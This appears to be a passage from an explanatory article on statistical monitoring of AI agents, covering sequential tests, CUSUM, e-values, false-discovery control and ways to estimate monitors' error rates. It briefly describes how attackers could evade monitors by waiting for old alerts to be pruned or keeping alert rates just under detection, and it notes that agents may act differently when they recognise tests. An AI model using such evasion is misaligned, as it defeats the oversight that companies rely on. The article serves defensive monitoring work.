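NET-VISA has advantages that a company monitoring AI agents would lack. Physical laws determine how long a wave takes to reach each station, and they don't change, whereas the behavior of AI agents can change when a new model is released. NET-VISA's training data also contained more than 8,000 events, at a rate of 4.6 an hour, and analysts had already reviewed them. The invented company has ten harmful workspaces and may not know which ones they are.

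Detailed models need a lot of data because they have many parameters. NET-VISA uses 15 weights to calculate the chance that one station detects one type of wave, which makes about 25,000 weights for 14 wave types and 120 stations. Basing each station's weights partly on the average across all stations keeps the estimates reasonable. A company could do the same for a new monitor that resembles its existing ones.

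When data are missing, experts guess the probabilities, as they did for most of the security networks that Chockalingam and colleagues reviewed. A guess can change the answer considerably. If faulty updates in the burst example had a prior probability of 0.5% instead of 2%, the probability of harmful behaviour after a burst would be 12.7% instead of 4.1%. With a prior of 5%, it would be 1.7%. Qin and Lee start with expert estimates and move each one slightly towards what happens in new cases. This works only for cases in which someone has found out what actually happened.

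Calculation can also be slow. No known method is fast for every Bayesian network, even when the answer only has to be approximate. NET-VISA took four and a half days to process a week of data on one processor core, and the centre needed a 160-core machine to keep up with the Tohoku aftershocks. Zhai and colleagues limit the size of their network by removing old alerts and keeping the resulting probabilities as new priors. A patient attacker could wait until earlier alerts have been removed, although any recorded changes to the system would remain.

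Causes left out of the model are harder to deal with, because nothing in the calculation shows that they are missing. If the analyst in the burst example had not thought of faulty updates, the network would give a 44.5% probability of harm after every burst, when the correct figure is 4.1%. NET-VISA has a similar gap because it assumes that events occur independently, which is false for aftershocks.

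The leak in a noisy-OR rule is meant to cover unknown causes, and it is the number an analyst is least able to estimate. In the burst example, the leak was 0.001, and the probability of harm after the monitor proved sound was 44.5%. That probability would be 7% with a leak of 0.01 and 89% with a leak of 0.0001. The company can estimate the leak by counting bursts on days when the monitor was sound and the agent was later found harmless. If bursts occur on one in a thousand such days, the company would need about 10,000 of them to see ten bursts.

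A partial safeguard is to check whether any hypothesis fits the observations well. If the observations are very improbable under all of them, the true cause may be missing from the network, and a reviewer should look at the case whatever the posterior probabilities are. The older conflict measure that Onnes and colleagues adapted can help, because it becomes positive when observations that normally occur together do not. Neither check would reveal that the network omits the faulty update, because a burst of alerts from a faulty monitor looks just like one caused by a harmful agent.

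## Evidence that builds up over time

A monitor that checks the same account in every session can produce strong evidence even if each alert is weak. Suppose it fires in 5% of sessions on harmless accounts and 15% of sessions on harmful ones. One alert has a likelihood ratio of only 3. But if the sessions are conditionally independent, the ratios multiply across sessions as they do across monitors, and their logarithms add.

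With natural logarithms, an alert adds ln 3, or 1.0986, and a quiet session subtracts 0.1112, because ln(0.85 / 0.95) = −0.1112. A harmful account gains on average

0.15 × 1.0986 − 0.85 × 0.1112 = 0.0703

per session, and a harmless account loses about 0.051. Evidence of 1,000 to 1 would raise a base rate of 0.1% to about 50%. It corresponds to a total of ln 1,000, or 6.91, which a harmful account reaches after about 6.91 / 0.0703 ≈ 98 sessions. By then the monitor has fired in about 15 of them, compared with 5 for a harmless account. The time varies a lot between accounts, with a standard deviation of about 60 sessions.

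### Wald's two thresholds

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT), which turns this running total into a decision. After each session, the company compares the likelihood ratio so far with two thresholds:

- If the ratio is at least 1/α, it decides that the account is harmful.
- If the ratio is at most β, it decides that the account is harmless.
- Otherwise, it waits for the next session.

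Here α is the highest acceptable probability of calling a harmless account harmful, and β is the highest acceptable probability of calling a harmful account harmless. With α = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the thresholds are 1,000 and 0.05, or 6.91 and −3.00 on the logarithmic scale. A harmless account takes about 59 sessions on average to reach the lower threshold.

Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, compare the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) with the best test of a fixed sample size. Both tests are used to tell a fair coin from one that lands on heads 60% of the time, with a 5% chance of each kind of mistake. The fixed test needs 280 flips. The SPRT needs about 138 on average if the coin is fair and 139 if it is biased. If the coin lands on heads 55% of the time, which matches neither hypothesis, the SPRT's average rises to about 235, and both tests detect the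 bias only about half the time.

A similar mismatch matters more in monitoring, because accounts set off the monitor at different rates. In the example, an account's total rises in the long run only if the monitor fires in more than 9.2% of its sessions. A careful attacker who sets it off in 8% of sessions looks more innocent as the record grows. The total for a harmless customer whose ordinary work sets it off in 10% of sessions reaches 1,000 to 1 after about 700 sessions.

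### A change at an unknown time

The SPRT assumes that an account has been either harmful or harmless from the start, but an attacker may take over an account that was harmless for months. After 200 harmless sessions, a running total with no lower threshold would be about −10. After a takeover, it would take about 144 sessions to return to zero and another 98 to reach 6.91.

E. S. Page's *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) statistic, published in 1954, avoids this delay by never letting the total fall below zero:

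S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log likelihood ratio of session t)

The company raises an alarm when S_t passes a threshold. With a threshold of 6.91, it detects a takeover after an average of at most about 90 sessions, however long the account's good record was.

The drawback is that every harmless account will cause a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Statisticians therefore describe a CUSUM by its *average run length*, the average number of observations before a false alarm. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* that, in general, a threshold of 1/α on the likelihood-ratio scale guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α. A threshold of 1,000 therefore guarantees at least 1,000 sessions. The actual figure here is much higher, roughly 30,000, but a company with 10,000 harmless accounts that each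 run one session a day would still get a false alarm about every three days.

All of this assumes that the company knows the monitor's rates. If the rates are wrong, a CUSUM can take longer to detect a real change than to raise a false alarm. *Many Steps into One* (2026) traces this problem in earlier research.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A company might prefer a simpler test, such as flagging any account with at least 10 alerts in its first 100 sessions. A harmless account has a 2.8% chance of being flagged by this test. If the company repeats such a test every day on the data so far, that chance rises, because each check could wrongly flag the account. For a standard test with a 5% error rate, ten evenly spaced checks raise the overall error rate to about 19%.

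With no limit on the number of checks, a conventional test's false positive rate can reach 100%. In simulations in *Always Valid Inference* (2015), it was more than double the intended rate by 10,000 observations. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) reports 10,000 simulated comparisons between two groups with identical response rates. Under continuous checking, the share of comparisons in which a conventional test wrongly detected a difference approached 100%.

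A running likelihood ratio does not have this problem. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on harm in every session. An alert triples the money, and a quiet session leaves 89.5% of it. On a harmless account, the average result of one bet is

0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 = 1

so the gambler can't expect to make a profit, whatever rule decides when to stop. The chance of ever having 1,000 dollars is therefore at most 1 in 1,000. This is *Ville's inequality*, and it explains the upper threshold of 1/α in the SPRT. In the example, the actual chance is about 0.07%.

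### E-values and what averaging costs

An *e-value* is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. Here the hypothesis is that the account is harmless. The likelihood ratio from one session is an e-value, and so is the payoff per dollar staked on any other bet that makes no profit on average when the account is harmless. An *e-process* is a running series of e-values whose value at stopping still averages at most 1 under this hypothesis, whenever someone chooses to stop.

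A bad guess about how harmful accounts behave makes the evidence grow more slowly but doesn't cause extra false alarms. The guarantee does depend on the false-alarm rate, so it fails for the customer with alerts in 10% of sessions.

Multiplying e-values over time is valid if each factor is an e-value given everything that happened before. The sessions don't have to be independent, but the company must update the false-alarm rate when earlier sessions make an alert more likely.

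When monitors report at the same moment and may share errors, the safe choice is to average their e-values. Vovk and Wang (2019) show in *E-values* that the average of e-values is always an e-value, however the sources depend on one another. They also prove that no other valid rule that treats all sources alike can exceed the average, except when the rule's own result is 1 or less and therefore of no use.

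Averaging can greatly understate the combined evidence. If monitors A, B and C all fire on a workspace, their ratios of 16, 20 and 25 average about 20. The correct ratio is their product, 8,000, if the monitors are independent, and still 560 in the version of the example where A and B share errors.

The loss is smaller when evidence accumulates over many sessions. Suppose that three monitors each fire in 5% of harmless and 15% of harmful sessions, and that the company combines their e-values within each session and then multiplies over time:

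| Method | Sessions to reach 1,000 to 1, if independent | Sessions to reach 1,000 to 1, if exact copies |
|---|---|---|
| Use one monitor | 98 | 98 |
| Average all three | 51 | 98 |
| Multiply all three | 33 | not valid |

Averaging the evidence from three independent monitors takes about 50% longer than multiplying it, but is still much faster than using one monitor. If the three monitors were copies of each other and the company multiplied their evidence anyway, about 7% of harmless accounts would eventually reach 1,000 to 1, a hundred times the share that should.

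### Bursts

One cause can set off many alerts within minutes. A broken script might make an agent retry a forbidden command in seven short sessions, causing seven alerts. If each alert tripled the odds that the account is harmful, the seven together would multiply those odds by 3⁷, or 2,187. That figure is too high because, after the script has caused one alert, more are likely whether or not the account is harmful.

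The simplest remedy is to count at most one alert per *window*, such as a day. The company then needs daily alert rates. If an account runs ten independent sessions a day, the monitor fires at least once on 40% of days for a harmless account and 80% for a harmful one, a ratio of 2. Evidence of 1,000 to 1 then takes about 20 days instead of 10. This loses less evidence when alerts do come in bursts, because the discarded repeats contained little information. A burst that runs past midnight still counts twice.

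*Decay* avoids the fixed boundary by giving less weight to an alert that closely follows another. One possible weight is 1 − e^(−gap), where gap is the number of hours since the previous alert. An alert counts for about 2% of a full alert if it comes one minute after the previous one, and 95% if it comes three hours after. The seven alerts from the broken script, a minute apart, together count as about 1.1 alerts.

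Some systems instead let all old evidence fade, so that one burst doesn't mark an account forever. This can prevent evidence from slowly building up to the threshold. If evidence loses half its weight every 30 sessions, a harmful account's total levels off at about 3.1 on average, less than half of the 6.91 required. The average reaches 6.91 only if the half-life is about 68 sessions or more.

A *self-exciting model*, also called a Hawkes process, describes the bursts directly. Each alert temporarily raises the rate of further alerts:

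rate at time t = μ + Σ α e^(−β(t − t_i))

The sum runs over the earlier alerts, at times t_i. μ is the background rate, α is the jump in the rate after each alert (unrelated to the error rate α above), and β is how fast the jump fades. Suppose harmless accounts have a background rate of 0.01 alerts an hour, and each alert raises the rate by 3 an hour, fading with β = 4. Each alert then causes an average of 0.75 further alerts, so an average burst contains four alerts.

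If harm triples the background rate and changes nothing else, an alert after a long quiet period has a ratio of 0.03 / 0.01 = 3. A second alert one minute later has a ratio of

(0.03 + 2.81) / (0.01 + 2.81) ≈ 1.007

Together, the seven alerts have a ratio of about 3.1 instead of 2,187. The model can also treat harmful and harmless bursts differently. If data theft causes longer bursts than broken scripts do, the length of a burst becomes evidence, which a one-alert window would discard. But the company has to estimate several more numbers, and it may have data on very few bursts from harmful accounts.

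### Watching thousands of accounts

An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is likely to happen to some of 10,000 accounts. If 9,990 of the accounts are harmless, the evidence against about seven of them will eventually reach 1,000 to 1 by chance. If the evidence against all ten harmful accounts also reaches that level, about 59% of the flagged accounts are harmful. An analyst who knows the base rate doesn't need to correct for these false flags, because the prior odds of 1 to 999 already account for them.

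*False-discovery-rate control* is useful when the base rate is unknown. The false-discovery rate is the average share of flagged accounts that are harmless. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard method of limiting it in 1995. It uses *p-values*, each of which is the probability that a harmless account would produce a record at least as suspicious as the one observed. For K accounts and a target rate q:

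1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × q / K.
3. Flag the first k accounts.

With 10,000 accounts and a target of 10%, flagging ten accounts requires all ten p-values to be 0.0001 or lower. The guarantee holds if the p-values are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. To allow for any dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli's version divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is about 9.8 here and lowers the limit to about 0.00001.

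The version for e-values, called e-BH, needs no such correction (Ramdas and Wang cover it in a chapter). It finds the largest k for which the k largest e-values are all at least K / (k × q), and flags those k accounts. Flagging ten accounts requires an e-value of at least 10,000 for each, which a harmful account takes about 131 sessions to reach.

Methods that allow for dependence between accounts still need the correct false-alarm rate. If an update to the monitor raised its false-alarm rate from 5% to 10% on every account, evidence would start to build up against thousands of harmless accounts at the same time, and their running totals would no longer be e-processes. The false-discovery rate is also an average, so a company could meet a 10% target with no false flags in most weeks and hundreds in one.

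### Sequential tests on language models

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies these tests to AI agents to detect runs in which the agent will fail at its task. A separate verifier model scores the agent's work after each step. The program then estimates how many times more probable the whole sequence of scores so far is in failed runs than in successful ones, so it doesn't assume that the steps are independent. It learns to estimate this ratio from one set of past runs and uses another set to choose the threshold for flagging a run.

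They tested the method on six datasets of mathematics and general questions. On one of them, HotpotQA, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%, the results were:

| Method | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier score, no adjustment | 84% | 60% |
| Sequential test with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 84% | 41% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Verifier score with a calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |

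The test based on Ville's inequality slightly exceeded the limit, probably because its likelihood ratios were estimates. E-valuator avoids this by also calibrating the threshold. Its flags have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5, which may be enough for stopping runs that will fail but is far too low for finding rare harm. Even the savings from stopping early were modest. On a mathematics dataset, stopping flagged runs cut the agent's output by 16% and lost 14% of its correct answers, though the verifier-based alternatives cut output by less than 2% for a comparable loss.

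In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) questioned whether the added complexity is worthwhile. They compared two versions of E-valuator with a single calibrated threshold on the latest score, using mathematics problems and conversations in which people tried to obtain harmful answers. The threshold was competitive in how many bad outputs it caught, and it caught them earlier. On the mathematics problems, it flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. One version of E-valuator also exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on one model. Low limits like these matter most when harm is rare.

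The two papers seem to disagree about speed. Sadhuka and colleagues found that E-valuator flagged failures after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives. Part of the explanation may be that Schirmer and colleagues average only over the failures each method caught, so a method that also catches difficult cases late can look slower. They also tested on short sequences. A threshold on the latest score ignores earlier scores, so it could not detect the account in the earlier example, whose evidence is 15 weak alerts in 98 sessions.

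Other work looks for changes in a whole system. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that companies should monitor deployed models this way because users, tools and the models themselves keep changing. Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on notes an AI system drafted from doctors' appointments at the University of California, San Francisco. They built test streams from notes written in the 60 days before and after a known model update. Their program learns from past notes what seems to have changed, bets that the next note will show the same change, and compares that note with 30 notes from before the update.

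These adaptive monitors detected the update substantially faster than monitors that looked for a fixed kind of change. One version used a language model to propose readable yes-or-no questions, which also helped show what was different. The alarm was correct, but the change was an improvement, as doctors less often had to restructure the drafts or delete unnecessary text after the update.

A rule that works on one model may fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini and applied unchanged to two other models. Each model had 18 conversations with a scheduled change. The rule detected 6 of the changes on one model and 1 on the other within 33 turns. A simpler threshold on a different score detected 11 and 16, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without a change. These tests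 included a normal period from which to estimate a false-alarm rate, which the original conversations lacked because performance began to decline at the first turn.

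## Estimating hit rates and false-alarm rates

In the invented company, monitor A's hit rate is 0.8 by assumption. A real company has to estimate its monitors' rates, and every source of data is biased. The main sources are human review of flagged cases, random audits of unflagged logs, planted test cases, past incidents, and agreement among the monitors.

### What reviewing flagged cases leaves out

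Suppose reviewers open all 508 workspaces that A flags and find harm in 8. A's precision is then 1.6%. They can also estimate its false-alarm rate at about 5%, because A flagged 500 of the nearly 10,000 harmless workspaces. But they can't calculate its hit rate, which is 8 divided by the total number of harmful workspaces, because nobody has looked for the ones A missed. The hit rate would be 80% if A missed 2 and 10% if it missed 72, and the reviewers would have seen the same 508 workspaces in both cases.

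Precision is enough to interpret an alert from A on its own, but the hit rate matters for interpreting the absence of an alert and for knowing how much harm the company is missing.

Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example of 500 patients scanned for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. If we count only the patients who have biopsies, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, a hit rate of 91%.

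The correction scales each group up to its full size:

- Abnormal scans: 50/75 × 100 ≈ 67 cancers
- Normal scans: 5/40 × 400 = 50 cancers

The corrected hit rate is 67/117, or 57%. This assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors also chose patients with worrying symptoms, the 40 biopsies would overstate how many cancers the scan missed. A company has the same problem if it opens unflagged workspaces mainly after complaints.

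The corrected figure also depends heavily on the exact number of missed cancers found. It would be 77% with 2 missed cancers among the 40 biopsies, and 87% with 1. Cronin and Vickers simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had their true condition checked. The corrected estimates of a test's overall accuracy were about as precise as those from a fully checked study of 100 people.

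### Random audits and the rule of three

To find out what A misses, the company has to read unflagged logs. Of the 9,492 workspaces that A does not flag, 2 are harmful. If auditors read the logs of 300 of these workspaces, chosen at random, there is a 94% chance that they find neither harmful one.

Observing no events in n independent cases still puts an upper limit on the event's probability, p. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so with 95% confidence p is at most about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications.

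For the audit, the limit is 3/300, or 1%, so A could have missed as many as 95 harmful workspaces, and its hit rate could be as low as 8%. To show that A catches at least half of the harmful workspaces, auditors would have to read about 3,000 unflagged workspaces and find no harmful ones.

The same rule applies to false alarms. If a monitor raises no alarms in n harmless cases, its false-alarm rate is at most about 3/n. Supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 audited harmless cases without a false alarm. A single false alarm raises the requirement to about 47,000. The cases also have to be independent, so 30,000 sessions from 50 accounts provide less information than 30,000 independent cases.

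Auditors can find more harmful workspaces by reading a larger share of some groups than of others. In the version of the example with independent monitors, A leaves 2 harmful workspaces unflagged. B or C flags about 470 of the workspaces that A does not, and these include an average of 1.6 of the 2 harmful ones. A random sample of the same size would include an average of 0.1. Auditors still need to sample the other 9,022 workspaces, because those may contain harm that none of the monitors can detect.

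Each harmful workspace found in a sample must count as all the workspaces it represents. Suppose auditors read all 470 workspaces and find 2 that are harmful, then read one in 20 of the rest. If they find no more harmful workspaces, A's estimated hit rate is 8/10. If they find one more, it counts as 20, and the estimate drops to 8/30, or 27%.

Reviewers' mistakes can distort the estimated hit rate even more. Suppose reviewers read every workspace and recognise all harm, but wrongly label 1% of harmless workspaces as harmful. They would report 13 harmful workspaces among those A flags and 97 among the others, so A's hit rate would appear to be 12%. A second reviewer should therefore check every workspace that an audit labels harmful.

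A test can also look better than it is when its errors are correlated with those of the standard used to check it, as shown by earlier work cited in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance* (2022)). A reviewer who sees A's alert before reading the workspace may repeat A's mistakes, so reviewers should not know which workspaces A has flagged.

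### Small counts

A *Beta prior* lets an analyst combine a few observations with earlier knowledge. Beta(*a*, *b*) describes uncertainty about a rate, roughly as if the analyst had already seen *a* events in *a* + *b* cases. After *r* events in *n* new cases, it becomes Beta(*a* + *r*, *b* + *n* − *r*), whose mean is (*a* + *r*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

Suppose a monitor catches 8 of 10 known harmful cases. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats all hit rates as equally likely, the posterior distribution for the monitor's hit rate is Beta(9, 3). The posterior mean is 75%, and there is a 95% probability that the hit rate lies between 48% and 94%.

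The prior matters most when the count is zero. Suppose A, B and C have never all fired on any of the company's 9,990 harmless workspaces. The raw false-alarm rate is zero, which would make the likelihood ratio infinite. If the hit rate for all three together is 24%, a Beta(1, 1) prior on the false-alarm rate gives a 71% probability of harm after three alerts. Beta(0.5, 0.5), another standard choice for an analyst with little prior knowledge, gives 83%.

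Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe a real case. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder affected about one baby in 250,000. The probability that she had it depended on the assumed false-alarm rate:

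| Estimate of the false-alarm rate | Value | Probability of the disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0 | 100% |
| Posterior average from a Beta(1, 999) prior | 1 in 14,000 | 5.3% |
| Upper limit from the rule of three | 3 in 13,000 | 1.8% |

Winkler and his co-authors based the Beta prior on information about the test and conversations with medical experts. Using the upper limit makes the disorder seem less likely, even though the limit looks cautious. In monitoring, a deliberately high false-alarm rate likewise makes real harm seem less likely. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits makes the result more pessimistic than the 5% level suggests.

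### Planted test cases

The company can measure the hit rate directly by planting known harmful cases. If it plants 50 and A flags 40, the estimated hit rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%.

The planted cases have to produce the data that each monitor reads. A written transcript is enough to test monitor A, but monitor B reads activations from a running model and monitor C reads network traffic. To test all three together, testers have to run an agent that performs the harmful task in a workspace where it can do no real damage. These runs also show how often A and B fire on the same harmful cases. Testers should record which cases they planted so that analysts can leave them out of the base rate, but they should not tell the reviewers which cases are planted.

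Planting cases measures the hit rate only for the kinds of harm that testers thought of. Suppose half of the 50 cases were obvious and half subtle, and A caught 24 of the obvious ones and 16 of the subtle ones. If nine in ten real cases are subtle, A's real hit rate is about 67%. An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test.

The company could also plant harmless cases by adding security training material to some workspaces to see whether A and B both fire. These cases show only how the monitors handle that material, so the company still needs random audits to learn how common it is.

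### Past incidents

Past incidents involve real harm, but the company knows only about the ones somebody noticed. Suppose it has records of 12 incidents. It discovered 8 because A raised an alert and the other 4 through customer complaints, and A had also fired on 2 of those 4. Dividing 10 by 12 gives a hit rate of 83%, but this includes the 8 incidents that the company found because A fired. The 4 incidents found through complaints give a fairer estimate of 50%, though from very few cases. They may also be unrepresentative, because customers tend to notice some kinds of harm more than others.

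Engineers often write rules in response to past incidents, and testing a rule on those same incidents makes it look better than it is. Cao and colleagues avoided this by testing their rules on later incidents. The company also needs the original logs, not only reports written afterwards.

### Estimating rates from agreement

If the monitors are conditionally independent, the flags from one can help to estimate another's hit rate. Suppose reviewers confirm harm in 6 of the workspaces that B flags. A, whose hit rate is 80%, should also have flagged 4.8 of them on average, whatever B's hit rate is. In the version of the example where A and B share errors, A flags 5.6 of the 6 on average. Its hit rate then appears to be 93%, which is too high because the harm B can detect is not a random sample of all harm.

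This method still needs reviewers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates without knowing any true answers. Their example was patient records, in which different observers' answers may contain errors. As *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains, their model is naive Bayes with the truth hidden, so it too assumes conditional independence. Applied to monitors, the algorithm works like this:

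1. Guess which cases are harmful, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate the base rate and each monitor's hit rate and false-alarm rate.
3. Use those rates and Bayes' rule to calculate a new probability of harm for each case.
4. Recalculate the rates, counting a case with a 59% probability as 0.59 of a harmful case and 0.41 of a harmless one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

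Suppose three new monitors, D, E and F, check 1,200 agent runs, and nobody knows that 200 of the runs are harmful:

| Monitors that fire | Runs | Monitors that fire | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, E and F | 74 | D only | 90 |
| D and E | 80 | E only | 80 |
| D and F | 36 | F only | 164 |
| E and F | 26 | None | 650 |

By majority vote, 216 runs are harmful. D fired on 190 of these, so its first estimated hit rate is 88%. It also fired on 90 of the other 984, a false-alarm rate of 9%. For the 36 runs that D and F flag and E does not, the odds of harm are the prior odds multiplied by one ratio for each monitor:

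0.22 × 9.6 × 0.18 × 3.8 ≈ 1.45

This is a probability of 59%, so these runs count as about 21 harmful and 15 harmless ones in the next step. The estimates change as follows, with the hit rate first and the false-alarm rate second:

| Monitor | After majority vote | After one update | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 88%, 9% | 87%, 10% | 90%, 10% |
| E | 83%, 8% | 81%, 9% | 80%, 10% |
| F | 63%, 17% | 54%, 19% | 50%, 20% |

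The final figures equal the true rates because the counts in this example match the independence assumption exactly. Real counts would contain random error. The algorithm takes many rounds to reach these figures, and Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure".

Estimating hit rates and false-alarm rates without outside information requires at least three monitors. Three monitors provide seven independent frequencies, just enough to estimate three hit rates, three false-alarm rates and a base rate. Two monitors provide only three frequencies for five unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method with only two language-model classifiers, but started it from 400 human labels.

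The algorithm finds two groups of cases that explain the pattern of alerts. It cannot determine which group is harmful, so an analyst has to assume that the monitors do better than chance. The groups also might not correspond to harm at all.

### When monitors copy one another

In the version of the invented company where A and B share errors, the algorithm goes badly wrong. Even with exact frequencies for every pattern of alerts, the model that fits best has these rates:

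| | True value | Estimate without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of harm | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| Hit rate of A | 80% | 93% |
| Hit rate of B | 60% | 70% |
| Hit rate of C | 50% | 3% |

A and B often fire together, mostly on harmless workspaces, and this is the largest pattern in the data. The model treats the cause of this pattern as "harm", so A and B appear accurate and C, the monitor with the highest likelihood ratio, appears almost useless. If A and B fire and C does not, the model gives a 99.8% probability of harm, when the correct figure is 1.1%. More data would not help, since the model already fits the frequencies perfectly.

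*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a more extreme case. Five sources always give the same answer and are right half the time, while five other sources are independent and right 99% of the time. A model that assumes all ten are independent estimates the accuracy of the first five at 100% and that of the other five at 50%.

Snorkel is a system for *weak supervision*, which trains a classifier on labels from many imperfect sources instead of hand-made labels. Users write short programs that each vote on a case or abstain. Snorkel estimates the programs' accuracy from how they agree and disagree, combines their votes into a probability for each case, and trains a classifier on those probabilities. Weighting votes by estimated accuracy improved the final classifier's performance by 5.8% compared with equal weights. If monitors took the place of the programs, a monitor that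 did not run would count as abstaining.

Snorkel also looks for pairs of sources that agree more often than their estimated accuracy explains, and adds those correlations to the model. This works best when only a few pairs are related. In one test, adding too many correlations made the results worse. Ratner and colleagues still assume that users have a small set of labelled cases for development and another for testing.

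Other models address particular causes of shared errors. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds a measure of how hard each case is, since several raters may fail on the same hard case. *MetaBayesDTA* (2022) gives the example of a questionnaire that screens for dementia. The model fitted the data better when it allowed the questionnaire's errors to be related to those of the reference test, and its estimates of the questionnaire's hit rate and accuracy on healthy people both fell.

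When harm is rare, these methods are most useful for choosing what to review. Reviewers who labeled a few dozen of the workspaces that both A and B flag would find that most are harmless, which they could not learn from the agreement between A and B alone.

### Base rates for harm nobody has seen

If a harm has never happened at a company, such as an agent deleting a customer's backups, its base rate should still be set above zero. Otherwise, no amount of evidence could raise the probability above zero. If 10,000 workspaces have run for a year without a known case, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 cases per 10,000 workspaces a year. If the company would have noticed only half of such cases, the limit is 6 per 10,000.

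Experience with similar harms can provide a better starting point. Winkler and colleagues give the example of a new contrast agent, a substance that patients receive before an X-ray. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, so Winkler and colleagues chose a Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior with the same average. After 167 patients without a reaction, the estimated risk dropped to 0.022%.

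The estimate drops sevenfold on very little evidence, since even at the old risk we would expect only 0.25 reactions among 167 patients. It drops this much because the prior's first parameter, 0.042, puts most of the probability very close to zero. A Beta(1, 666) prior has almost the same average but would give a new estimate of 0.12%. It seems safer for a harm that a company has not yet seen, because a short period without incidents barely changes it.

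Since the base rate will often be a guess, the company should check how much depends on it. A tenfold error in either direction has these effects:

| Evidence | Base rate 0.01% | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert from A (ratio 16) | 0.16% | 1.6% | 14% |
| Three alerts, A and B share errors (ratio 560) | 5.3% | 35.9% | 85% |
| Three independent alerts (ratio 8,000) | 44% | 88.9% | 98.8% |

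On the base-10 logarithmic scale, a tenfold error shifts the score by 1, slightly less than an alert from A does. In the middle row, that shift is enough to change the assessment between probably harmless and probably harmful. An assessment should therefore give the range, unless the same action would be right throughout it.

### Validating a monitor of AI logs

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, applies several of these ideas to AI logs. It recommends running the monitor, selecting a validation set from its results, obtaining correct labels and comparing them with the monitor's results. The set should cover every category the monitor can report and include cases near its threshold. It should also include cases the monitor did not flag, so that the researcher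 can find misses. Ideally, the people who label the cases should not know the monitor's answers.

In the guide's worked example, a language model reads transcripts of agents attempting cybersecurity tasks and classifies whether and how the agent refused. One researcher labelled the validation set. On 400 samples, the monitor had an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting refusals and chose correctly among four labels 99% of the time. The guide mentions both GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 for this test, so it is unclear which model achieved the scores.

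After looking at the results, the team improved the definition of an indirect refusal and compared the monitor with the validation set again. Once a validation set has been used to improve a monitor, it is no longer an independent test of that monitor. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends using separate cases for the final check whenever possible.

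Refusals are also easier to validate than rare harm. Even if all 400 samples had been harmless and none had caused a false alarm, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.75%. At that rate, the invented company would get 75 false alerts for 10 harmful workspaces. Dubois and colleagues leave open how large the sample should be.

Kirgis and colleagues advise checking equal numbers of cases from each category and reporting measures such as precision. Sampling this way gives enough examples of each category, but it makes precision look too high. Monitor A's precision would be 94% on a set that was half harmful. For rare incidents such as a deleted database, they suggest concentrating on misses, because people can easily check the few cases that a monitor flags.

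### When the model or the monitor changes

All these estimates can become outdated. A new AI model may write in a different style, which changes how often a text classifier fires, and its internal activations may no longer match the patterns an activation probe learned to detect. Replacing a monitor can also change these rates. Dubois and colleagues say researchers need to revalidate the whole setup when they change the model that reads the logs.

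The number of alerts is easy to track but mainly reflects false alarms. If A's false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 10%, its alerts would roughly double. If its hit rate fell from 80% to 40%, they would drop only from about 508 to 504, well within ordinary variation. Repeating the 50 planted cases would make the lower hit rate obvious, because A would catch about 20 instead of 40. The testers have to run these cases again on the new model, since old transcripts would not show how it behaves.

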